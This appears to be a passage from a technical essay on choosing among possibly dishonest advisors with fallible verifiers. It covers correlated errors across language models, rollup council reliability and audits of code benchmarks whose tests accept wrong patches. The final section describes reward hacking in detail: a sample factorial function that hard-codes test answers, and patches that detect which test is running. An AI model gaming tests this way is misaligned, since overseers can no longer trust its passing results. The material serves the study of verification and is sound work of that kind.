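Errors also accumulate when the decider uses past verdicts to choose whom to trust. In the halving algorithm, for example, a single wrong verdict can remove the honest advisor. If the verifier wrongly marks 2% of the honest advisor's answers as mistakes, that advisor has less than a 50% chance of lasting 35 questions. Once it is gone, the decider may be left with advisors that have only been lucky so far, or with none.

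Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, give a version that tolerates up to k wrong verdicts against the best advisor. With n advisors, the number of mistakes is at most the largest whole number q for which

q ≤ log2 n + log2 [C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)],

where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from q. For k = 0 the second logarithm is zero, which gives the halving algorithm's bound of log2 n, or four mistakes for 16 advisors. For k = 1 the condition becomes q ≤ 4 + log2(1 + q). It holds for q = 7, since log2 8 is 3, and fails for q = 8. The price of tolerating one wrong verdict is therefore three more mistakes. For k = 2 the bound is nine, and for k = 5 it is 17.

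The method replaces each advisor with several imaginary variants and runs the halving algorithm on those. With 16 advisors and k = 1, it makes at most seven mistakes. If it made eight, each advisor would have nine variants: one that always repeats the advisor's answer, and eight that each reverse it at a different one of the decider's eight mistakes. The decider drops variants only when it makes a mistake, and each mistake removes at least half of those that remain. Eight mistakes would therefore reduce the 144 variants to at most 144/256, which is less than one, so none would be left. But one variant of the honest advisor reverses its answer exactly where the verdict was wrong, or never reverses it if no wrong verdict fell on one of the eight mistakes. The decider never drops that variant, so an eighth mistake is impossible.

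Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues relate the problem to a guessing game that the mathematician Stanisław Ulam proposed, in which some replies may be lies. Finding one number among 16 takes four yes-or-no questions if every reply is true, and seven if one may be a lie.

The bound applies to mistakes as scored by the verdicts, so the decider can actually make up to k more, or eight in the example. For the earlier case of 1,024 predictors and five wrong verdicts, the new bound is 26 scored mistakes and 31 real ones, compared with 36 and 41 for weighted majority. However, the decider must choose k in advance, and no deterministic method can do much better when k is large. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite a proof that any such method makes at least 2k + log2 n mistakes on some series of questions. If verdicts are wrong on 2% of 10,000 questions, k is about 200, and the worst case is at least 404 mistakes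 even with only 16 advisors.

### Do separate sources make separate mistakes?

A decider that cannot rely on repeating one check may use several verifiers or advisors built by different people. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the system follows the majority output.

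Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on 27 programs. Students at two universities each wrote one program, without discussing the work with each other, from the same specification for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs.

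But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, close to the rate of 0.001 used above, so the data can show what a decider would gain from three separately written checks. By Knight and Leveson's counts of joint failures, three programs picked at random all fail on about one input in a million, compared with about one in six billion if failures were independent. Three programs are still far better than one, but they fail together about 7,000 times as often as independence would imply.

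About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Using two universities did not prevent this, because all the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis occurred at both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers disputed their account in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

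Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 made two or more programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from the same geometry mistake, made by programs from different agents and in different languages. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, these programs drew the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

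Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on fewer than one input. Ron and colleagues read the improvement as strong evidence for using several versions. That is fair if the aim is fewer failures, but the improvement is much weaker support for a guarantee, since the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

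*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models, though most of the models were smaller or older than the best available. On an average problem, 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have given, and only 24% when all five came from one model. Asking a model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference, so a decider has to use different models to get variety.

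Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answer, which is worse for a decider than different wrong answers to the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs, so errors may not become more independent as models improve.

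Chance may be too low a baseline for how often two models agree on a wrong answer. If one wrong option is especially tempting, two models with nothing in common will often both choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with how often other models agree on wrong answers to the same question. This comparison helps identify which models resemble each other. A decider that counts votes is misled whether or not the models are similar, because a tempting option also leads them to make the same mistake.

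*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a decider can lose by voting. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a decider with a perfect verifier could have reached that score. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, but a perfect verifier would still accept them.

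The pattern extends to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of this correlation may come from the events themselves, since an unlikely outcome produces a large error for every forecaster.

Errors that an advisor and the verifier share are even more dangerous. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, wrong answers that matched the grading model's own mistakes were marked correct, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader. A panel of model judges helps less than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. If each judge accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, two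 independent judges would both accept about one in a million, while nine independent judges would all accept one in 10^27.

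## How many honest advisors are needed when the verifier can be fooled

A decider needs one honest advisor if its verifier is perfect and an honest majority if it has no verifier. With a fallible verifier, the requirement depends on how the errors arise. If the errors are independent, a small honest minority is enough. If the liars share an exploit, the decider again needs either an honest majority or a trusted fallback. The threshold formula, the impossibility argument and the agreement rule below are short derivations, not published theorems, and the worked examples are simple arithmetic. Published results are cited by author or title.

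### Independent slips

Suppose the decider checks every submission once, discards those that the verifier rejects and takes the most common answer among the rest. The h honest advisors all submit the right answer, the m dishonest ones all submit the same wrong answer, and the verifier errs independently on each submission. On average, h(1 − c) right submissions and m × s wrong ones pass. In a large pool the actual counts stay close to these averages, so the right answer wins if h(1 − c) is greater than m × s. Writing α for the honest share of the pool, h/n, turns this condition into

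α > s / (s + 1 − c).

With s = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. In a pool of 1,100 advisors, 200 honest advisors would get about 180 right submissions past the verifier, and 900 liars would get about 180 wrong ones past it. With 300 honest advisors and 800 liars, about 270 right submissions and 160 wrong ones would pass.

| False-acceptance rate (s) | False-rejection rate (c) | Honest share needed in a large pool |
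|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value below 1 | anything above 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

A verifier is uninformative whenever s = 1 − c, because it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. When s = c = 0.5, for example, it accepts half of each. Such a verifier removes the same proportion of votes from each side, so the decider still needs an honest majority, as it would in a plain vote.

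The formula combines two results that Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* for any system of unreliable problem-solvers. The first is that a verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by (1 − c)/s, provided that the verifier's errors are independent of how the answer came about. The second is that a majority vote among many independent voters converges on the truth if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. With s = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the factor is 4.5, so a pool with two honest advisors for every nine liars starts at odds of 2 to 9 and reaches even odds among the accepted answers. If an answer must pass two verifiers that err independently, the factors multiply to about 20, and the honest share needed for even odds falls from 18% to 4.7%. Aksu also shows that verifiers with a factor of exactly 1 add nothing, however many the decider uses.

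In a small pool the actual counts can be far from the averages. Suppose a pool of ten has one honest advisor, with s = 0.05 and c = 0. The honest share is 10%, about twice the threshold of 4.8%. The verifier rejects all nine wrong submissions 63% of the time (0.95^9), leaving the honest answer unopposed. Exactly one wrong submission passes 30% of the time, which produces a tie, and two or more pass 7% of the time and outvote the honest advisor. If the decider breaks ties at random, it is right 78% of the time. In a pool of 100 with ten honest advisors, the right answer wins outright about 98.5% of the time.

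The threshold applies to a decider that counts accepted submissions and ignores rejected ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 advisors are honest, the liars all submit the same wrong answer, and s = c = 0.1, so the threshold is 10%. About 45 right submissions and 95 wrong ones pass, and the wrong answer wins the vote. A decider that compares pass rates would instead pick the right answer, which passed about 90% of its checks, over the wrong one, which passed about 10%. The liars could prevent this comparison by submitting 950 different wrong answers, but then each would get at most one accepted vote, while the right answer would get about 45. If the decider can also repeat the check without limit, one honest advisor is enough again, because independent errors average out.

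*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which analyzes how to choose among answers that an imperfect verifier has accepted, points out that repeated verdicts on one answer are usually not independent in this way. Some wrong answers fool most judges, and for those a majority vote raises the false-acceptance rate. Suppose a typical wrong answer fools 70% of judges and a typical right answer convinces 90%. A majority of five judges accepts the wrong answer 84% of the time and the right one 99% of the time. The false-acceptance rate rises by a factor of 1.20 and the rate of accepting right answers by only 1.10, so the honest share needed rises slightly, from 44% to 46%. Requiring all five judges to accept would lower that share to 22%, but it would also reject 41% of right answers.

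### A shared exploit

The mathematics checker described earlier accepts 48,214 when the correct answer is 48,213, so if nine liars all submit 48,214, it accepts all nine. For that answer, s is 1 and the formula gives a threshold of 1/(2 − c), which is one half or slightly more. Comparing pass rates or repeating the check doesn't help, because both answers pass every time.

A cleverer rule can't help either. Suppose five advisors submit 48,213, the other five submit 48,214, and the checker accepts all ten. Either group may be the honest one, and the decider sees the same submissions and verdicts in both cases. Whatever rule it follows, even a randomized one, it therefore chooses 48,213 with the same probability q in both. It is right with probability q if the answer is 48,213 and 1 − q if the answer is 48,214, and these cannot both exceed one half.

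The argument also covers uneven splits if the decider assumes only that at least one advisor is honest. When one advisor submits 48,213 and nine submit 48,214, the lone advisor may be the only honest one or the only liar. Following the majority fails in the first case, and the one-honest-advisor guarantee has to cover both. If the decider can assume that most advisors are honest, it can follow the majority, because two opposing groups cannot both contain more than half of the advisors.

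If the verifier accepts many different wrong answers, the liars can do more damage by splitting into groups the same size as the honest group. Each group supports its own answer just as honest advisors would. With two honest advisors among ten, the decider faces five pairs, each supporting a different accepted answer, and no rule can guarantee more than one chance in five of choosing the right one. With one honest advisor among ten, the limit is one chance in ten, which the decider could reach by picking an advisor at random.

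The argument assumes that the liars can imitate honest advisors in every respect, including their answers to follow-up questions and their past records, and that the verifier returns the same verdicts in each situation. Binary search over a computation avoids the problem because the client executes the disputed step correctly, so its verdict depends on which server is honest. Knowing the flaw can also help. If the decider knew that the checker accepts answers that are one too high but never one too low, it could conclude when both numbers pass that the lower one, 48,213, is correct. But a decider that understood the flaw this well could probably also repair it.

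Researchers in distributed computing use the same kind of argument for networks in which some computers are malicious. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest case. Suppose every honest computer starts with the value 1, and the malicious computers, which make up at least half of the network, all claim to have started with 0. The honest computers then cannot reliably agree on 1.

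A sequel, *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), proved how much trusted information such a network needs. The computers must learn a long string of bits from a reliable source, and they try to share the work so that each makes fewer queries. If at most four of ten computers are dishonest, they can appoint a committee of nine for each bit. The remaining computer accepts a value once five committee members have reported it, because at least one of the five must be honest.

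If half or more of the computers may be dishonest and messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, every deterministic method requires some honest computer to query the entire string itself. With randomness, some computer must still query more than half of the string in some cases. To prove this, Augustine and colleagues considered an honest computer that at first receives messages only from dishonest ones, because messages from the other honest computers are late. The dishonest computers behave exactly as honest ones would if every bit were 0. If the string contains a single 1, the honest computer can detect it only by querying that bit. It cannot wait for the late messages, because half of the computers may be dishonest and might never send any.

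Honest advisors can also disagree, and a bare majority is then not enough to be certain which answer is most common among them. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) proves that the winning answer is also the most common among the honest agents if it leads by more votes than there can be liars. Even if every possible liar voted for the winner, it would still be ahead without their votes. With ten agents and up to three liars, a seven-to-three vote is enough because the lead is four, but a six-to-four vote is not because the lead is only two. The paper's system normally requires a lead of one vote and allows for up to two liars, so its agreement with the honest plurality is observed rather than guaranteed.

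A system can also use advisors as its verifier, but then it has to assume that most of them are honest. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describes a design in which one group of language models writes answers and another group scores them. A dishonest evaluator may give full marks to its accomplices and zero to everyone else. The system therefore combines the score sheets by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a minority of evaluators cannot move arbitrarily far. Jo assumes an honest majority in both groups. In principle, one good answer would be enough if the evaluators scored reliably, but no reliable verifier checks the evaluators themselves.

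### Acting only on agreement

A shared exploit prevents the decider from choosing the right answer, but the decider may still recognize that it should not choose yet. Suppose a question has exactly one right answer, the verifier never rejects right answers (c = 0), and at least one advisor is honest. The right answer is then among the accepted ones, so any accepted wrong answer conflicts with it. A decider that checks every submission and acts only when all the accepted answers agree is therefore never wrong, even if s is 1 and all the other advisors are lying.

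A single liar who has an exploit for the verifier can block every decision by submitting a wrong answer that the verifier accepts alongside the honest advisor's. Such conflicts are rare if the verifier's errors are independent slips, but liars with an exploit can cause them as often as they choose. The decider therefore needs a trusted fallback to settle the conflicts, and enough capacity to use it every time one occurs.

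The fallback also identifies liars, because under these assumptions an honest advisor never submits a wrong answer. The decider can therefore permanently exclude every advisor it catches without excluding an honest one, and m liars can then block at most m decisions. Taylor's scheme for mixed predictors makes similar use of a human who settles disagreements. The limit on blocked decisions disappears if an excluded advisor can return under a new name, so a decider that accepts advice from anyone may have to charge for submissions or require a deposit that liars lose.

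False rejections weaken the rule because they can remove the right answer and leave only the exploit. With one honest advisor, a false rejection rate of c = 2% and a wrong answer that always passes, the decider sees a conflict 98% of the time and accepts the wrong answer without any warning the other 2%. With three honest advisors, if false rejections are independent slips, the verifier rejects all three right submissions only eight times in a million. If false rejections come from a fixed flaw, the verifier rejects the same right answer from all three advisors, and the error rate stays at 2%.

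A liar who knows of such a flaw can make these errors much harder to notice. It avoids conflicts by answering honestly until a question comes up whose right answer the verifier always rejects. It then submits its exploit, which is the only answer to pass. The decider sees agreement and acts without using the fallback, and the liar keeps a clean record.

The rule is less useful when a question has several right answers, though it is still safe if c = 0. When asked for a factor of 2^67 − 1, one honest advisor may name 193,707,721 and another 761,838,257,287. Both answers are correct and pass, so the decider can no longer treat disagreement as proof of dishonesty. If four right answers are equally likely and three honest advisors choose independently, all three agree only one time in 16, so the decider needs the fallback in 94% of cases.

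Sometimes the decider can restore a single right answer by asking a narrower question. If it asks for the smallest factor greater than 1 and both factors pass the division test, it can see which is smaller. Programs are harder, because two correct programs can differ in almost every line. The decider can compare their outputs instead of their text, but only on the inputs it tries. If it stops requiring agreement and uses any program that passes, it loses that protection and is as likely to choose a wrong program that passes the tests as a right one.

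### A short list and a little trusted data

A decider that cannot identify the right answer may still be able to narrow the choice. If at least two of ten advisors are honest and c = 0, the right answer has at least two accepted submissions. At most five answers can have that many, so the decider can narrow the choice to at most five. In general, if at least h of n advisors are honest and c = 0, the decider can narrow the choice to at most n/h answers, one of which is right.

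Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied this idea for statistical data in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. A share α of the data points comes from the distribution the learner is trying to learn about, and the rest may be anything, including points an adversary chose. In *list-decodable learning*, a term from earlier work, the learner returns a short list of estimates, at least one of which must be accurate. Charikar and colleagues introduced the semi-verified model, in which the learner also gets a small set of trusted data points and must return a single estimate.

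The learner has to return a list once α falls to one half. Suppose half of a set of height measurements centre on 170 cm and the other half centre on 190 cm, with the same spread. Nothing in the data shows which half is genuine, but the learner can still report that the true average is close to 170 or 190 cm. Charikar and colleagues found efficient methods for a wide class of problems with even smaller honest shares. These methods work because fake data can shift an estimate a lot only if it looks different from the genuine data, in which case it forms its own cluster.

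A learner can then use trusted data to pick from the list. Charikar and colleagues note that the number of trusted points needed should grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If each trusted point ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten points would narrow 1,024 candidates to one. Conversely, a learner that could succeed with two trusted points, but has none, can draw random pairs from the untrusted data and compute an estimate from each pair as if it were trusted. If a tenth of the data is genuine, about one pair in a hundred contains only genuine points, so a list of a few hundred estimates is likely to include a good one.

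Without outside information, the learner can only return a list of candidate answers. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) states that list-decodable methods provably cannot produce a single correct output. It proposes another use of trusted information, in which an algorithm given mostly bad data chooses which points an expert should verify. This resembles a decider that uses its fallback only in the most informative cases.

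A short list can also be too imprecise to be useful. The usual test case is estimating the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions. With a list of about 1/α estimates, the best one can still be off by about the square root of log(1/α) standard deviations. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) showed that a longer list can bring the error down to any chosen ε. The list needs about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) estimates, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and no method can do substantially better. This length does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows rapidly as ε shrinks. If the constant were 1 and a quarter of the data were genuine (α = 1/4), an error of half a standard deviation would need about 2,200 estimates, and an error of a tenth would need more than 10^80. The amount of trusted data required grows only with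 the logarithm of the list's length, so the method can still need far fewer trusted points than there are dimensions.

When the candidates are long strings, a decider can compare them directly and use the source to settle disagreements, as Augustine and colleagues do in the network setting. Given three versions of a million-bit string, one of them correct, a computer finds a position where two versions differ, queries that bit and discards every version that has it wrong. It needs at most two queries to find the correct version. If messages arrive on time, this technique lets a randomised protocol tolerate any share of dishonest computers short of the whole network while using few queries. The source must be completely reliable, though, because one false reply could eliminate the only correct version.

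The honest share can be small if each advisor answers several questions. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies reviewers who each give yes-or-no verdicts on r randomly chosen items. If honest reviewers make no errors and the decider knows the true values of a limited number of random items, it can recover almost all the others as long as the honest share exceeds 1/2^r. That means more than half of the reviewers for r = 1, but just over one in 1,024 for r = 10. If honest reviewers independently get each item wrong 10% of the time, the requirement for r = 10 rises to about one in 357.

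The method rules out combinations of values. Ten items have 1,024 possible combinations of yes-or-no values. If more than one reviewer in 1,024 is honest, the true combination makes up more than 1/1,024 of the reviews of those ten items. The liars can push other combinations above that level too, but not all of them, because the shares must add up to one, so the decider can rule out at least one combination for every set of ten items. These exclusions leave a limited number of substantially different ways to fill in the whole collection, and the decider uses the trusted values to choose one that is close to the truth.

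Meister and Valiant give an example with r = 2 in which the exclusions leave only two possibilities: every item is a yes, or every item is a no. As with 48,213 and 48,214, the reviews alone are not enough to tell which is true, but one trusted value is. Below the threshold, the liars can make every combination equally common, so the reviews contain no information. Above it, the method needs more reviewers than the number of items to the power r. For 100 items and ten reviews each, that is over 10^20 reviewers. The result shows what an honest minority can make possible in theory, but the method is impractical.

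### Backing a proof system with a council

Some real systems combine a fallible verifier with a group vote. An Ethereum rollup has a proof system that is meant to reject false results, and may also have a security council, a group of people who can overrule the proof system if it fails. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calculated when such a council helps in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025). He assumed that each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which means both signing wrong results and refusing to sign right ones, and that the proof system fails with probability p. He compared three arrangements:

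- **Council alone.** Four of seven members can overrule the proof system. The rollup fails if at least four are broken, which has probability 0.27%.
- **Proof system with a council.** Six of eight members are needed to overrule. The rollup fails if the proof system fails and at least three members are broken, since the other five are too few to correct it. It also fails if at least six members are broken, since they can impose a false result. The total is about 0.038p + 0.000023.
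- **Proof system alone.** The rollup fails with probability p.

| Failure probability of the proof system alone (p) | Council alone | Proof system with a council |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0062% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% |

The combination is the most reliable choice when p is between about 0.0024% (one in 41,000) and 7.1%. The lower limit is where it is as reliable as the proof system alone, p = 0.03809p + 0.0000234, and the upper limit is where it is as reliable as the council alone, 0.002728 = 0.03809p + 0.0000234. At p = 1%, the combination fails about 25 times less often than the proof system alone and about seven times less often than the council alone.

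Buterin cautions that council members are not independent. They may collude, or the same attacker may hack or coerce several of them. If all the members fail at once with probability 0.1%, the combination fails at least 0.1% of the time, however good the proof system is. The proof system alone then becomes the better choice once p falls below about 0.11%, instead of 0.0024%. The crossing point near 7% does not move, because the joint failure harms the council alone just as much. To reduce the risk, a rollup that uses the combination must have enough council members from outside its main organisation to block an override, though Buterin calls this protection far from perfect.

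He also describes a design that resembles the agreement rule. A rollup runs two different proof systems, and the council may act only when there is a provable bug, such as a disagreement between the two. Even then, it can only choose between the two results, so dishonest council members cannot impose a result of their own. A flaw in one proof system leads to a disagreement instead of a false result. As with advisors, the design offers no protection if both systems accept the same false result.

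The crossing points are only as reliable as the probabilities behind them. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), which rates rollups by how far they depend on trusted people, reproduces Buterin's chart but warns that the probabilities are subjective. The rating measures who can overrule the code rather than whether the code is correct, and the framework notes that a team could easily launch a very unsafe rollup that still earns the highest rating, for instance by relying on an experimental proof system.

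### When the verifier fails with the voters

A verifier can even make a vote less reliable if the same thing misleads both the verifier and the voters. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated this effect for nine simulated workers who each vote yes or no. In 90% of cases, the workers err independently, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. In the other 10%, they share a flaw, such as relying on the same misleading source, and each has an 80% chance of being wrong. The calculation used no real language models, so the results follow from these assumptions and don't measure how often such failures occur.

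Without checking, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases, compared with 1.96% if there were no shared failures. The model then adds a verifier whose verdict replaces the vote. The verifier is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases and always wrong when the workers share a failure. Checking every case gives an error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.80%, slightly worse than not checking. The verifier barely changes the error rate in ordinary cases, because the vote had already removed most errors there, and it gets wrong the few shared-failure cases that the majority got right.

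The same verifier helps if the decider uses it only for five-to-four votes, which lowers the overall error rate to 10.39%. On those votes the majority is wrong 26% of the time, and the verifier only 11.8% of the time. On a unanimous vote the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so replacing its verdict with the verifier's raises the error rate.

When the verifier errs 2% of the time in all cases, the best use of a limited number of checks depends on how often workers err in a shared failure. If each worker errs 80% of the time in a shared failure, the decider should check close votes first. If each errs 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, because nine workers agree on a wrong answer much more often when they share a flaw. The decider then gains most by checking unanimous votes first. With enough checks for 24% of cases, checking unanimous votes first gives an error rate of 6.73%,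 compared with 9.98% for checking the closest votes first and 9.41% for checking at random.

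## Audits of test suites that accept wrong programs

A test suite runs a program on a fixed set of inputs and accepts it if every output matches the expected one. An advisor that can read the suite can pass it without solving the task, by writing a program that recognizes the tested inputs. This is called special-casing. Suppose the task is to compute factorials, and the suite checks that the factorials of 0, 3 and 5 are 1, 6 and 120. This Python function passes:

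```python
def factorial(n):
    answers = {0: 1, 3: 6, 5: 120}
    return answers.get(n, 0)
```

The function looks up its input in a table and returns 0 for anything that isn't there. No factorial is 0, so the function is wrong for every input except the three in the suite.

The same suite would catch a common honest mistake, returning 0 for the factorial of 0. But adding tests doesn't prevent special-casing if the advisor can read them, because the advisor can pass a thousand tests with a table of a thousand entries. Secret inputs would expose the table almost every time, but somebody has to know the right outputs for them. Benchmarks usually come with a reference solution that supplies those outputs, but a decider that needs advice usually doesn't have one.

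### How often wrong programs pass

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A proposed fix, or patch, counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to write patches meant to be wrong but still pass, and let it try again after seeing which tests had failed. The model produced at least one passing patch for 14 of 49 tasks.

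Rajan first reported that tests accepted wrong patches on 28.5% of tasks, but has since lowered the figure to 22.4%. On three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only patches that passed were equivalent to the reference fix, so they were correct even though the attacker had tried to write wrong ones. Later papers still cite the 28.5% figure, including those by Gupta and Joshi and by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026).

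Several of the other patches special-cased the tests. One was supposed to make a web framework return binary data correctly, but it returned the text "memoryview" for every such input because that was the text in the test. Another checked whether either of two specific tests was running and changed its behavior only then.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. These are Rajan's results for the same 49 tasks:

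| Attacker | What counts as a wrong patch | Tasks that accept one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | It fails on an input stated in the bug report | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A person who read it judged it a hack | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | It behaves differently from the reference fix | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | It behaves differently from the reference fix | 32.0% |
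| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | It behaves differently from the reference fix | 57.8% |

An audit like this gives a rate only for the wrong programs the attacker tried. The best possible attack could give a higher rate, and here a stronger attacker found far more weak tasks with the same tests. The highest figure may be too high, since nobody read the stronger model's patches and some may be valid alternative fixes. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

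The guarantee that one honest advisor is enough depends more on the share of tasks for which some wrong program passes the tests than on the tests' average error rate, because a dishonest advisor that has found such a program will always pass.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) studied programs that recent models wrote to solve benchmark tasks, not to fool the tests. For each program that passed, an AI agent looked for requirements the program might violate and wrote tests for them, keeping only tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent discarded tests for requirements that were not part of the task. A program that failed any remaining test counted as wrong.

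| Benchmark | Programs | Passed | Passed but judged wrong | Share of passes that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| All five benchmarks | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 26% |

The last column gives s, estimated from Yao and colleagues' counts on the assumption that every program that failed the original tests was wrong. The estimate barely varies, while the share of passes that were wrong varies almost sixfold. SWE-bench Verified looks much more reliable than DeepSWE mainly because models solve more of its tasks, so there are fewer wrong programs that could pass. If the original tests also rejected some correct programs, s is higher than the table shows.

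Rajan's results for DeepSWE look very different. Of 1,344 passing programs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Rajan used a newer version of the benchmark and different submissions, but much of the gap probably comes from the standard of proof. Rajan found that 542 of the programs, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong. In a stricter review, a model confirmed 12 of the 47 as wrong, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats 0.9% as a lower bound. Together, the two results leave the true rate very uncertain.

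A decider without a reference solution could compare the outputs of the accepted programs and send any disagreement to its trusted fallback. Rajan's figures suggest that this would produce many false alarms, because most of the differences that reviewers examined closely were harmless or hard to judge.

Wrong programs for the same task also tend to fail in the same way. In a cheaper version of their method, Yao and colleagues examined at most three programs per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This caught 72.4% of the programs that the full method rejected, at 15.4% of the cost. However, about half of its rejections were of programs that the full method accepted, often over requirements that the task had left unclear. An older method that strengthens a suite without using any submissions caught only 9.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from examining actual wrong programs.

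### Tests that reject correct programs

Stricter tests can also be wrong. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined 2,821 submissions from a small model that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 48% were clearly wrong. For two other small models, the figures were 45% and 63%. Counting every such submission as a false acceptance by the original tests could therefore overstate the number of false acceptances by a factor of about two.

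Benchmark tests often require something that isn't in the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and Rajan cites its finding that 59.4% had flawed tests. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In July OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and again found tests that reject correct solutions.

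*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a larger audit, covering 2,265 tasks from the training collection SWE-Gym. Two AI models each wrote solutions based on a reasonable reading of the task and ran them. On 1,091 tasks (48%), the tests rejected a solution that at least one model still considered reasonable after both had reviewed disputed cases. The models agreed on 963 of these. These figures measure the share of flawed tasks, not c, because a flawed task's tests may still accept other correct solutions.

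Repairing a test suite is slow and can introduce new errors. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision of SWE-bench Pro in which the developers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and found hacks that passed the tests on 23. One task required a program that rewrites search queries, and the hack was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another required a security option that blocks dangerous arguments, and the hack blocked only the two used in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan could not determine whether it was correct.

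Rajan also had a language model write extra tests to block known hacks. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference solution. In a run that did not check tests against that solution, an AI judge declared seven of eight weak tasks repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one repair. The decider should therefore run every new test on both a known correct program and the hack it is meant to catch.

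### Tests that no correct program can pass

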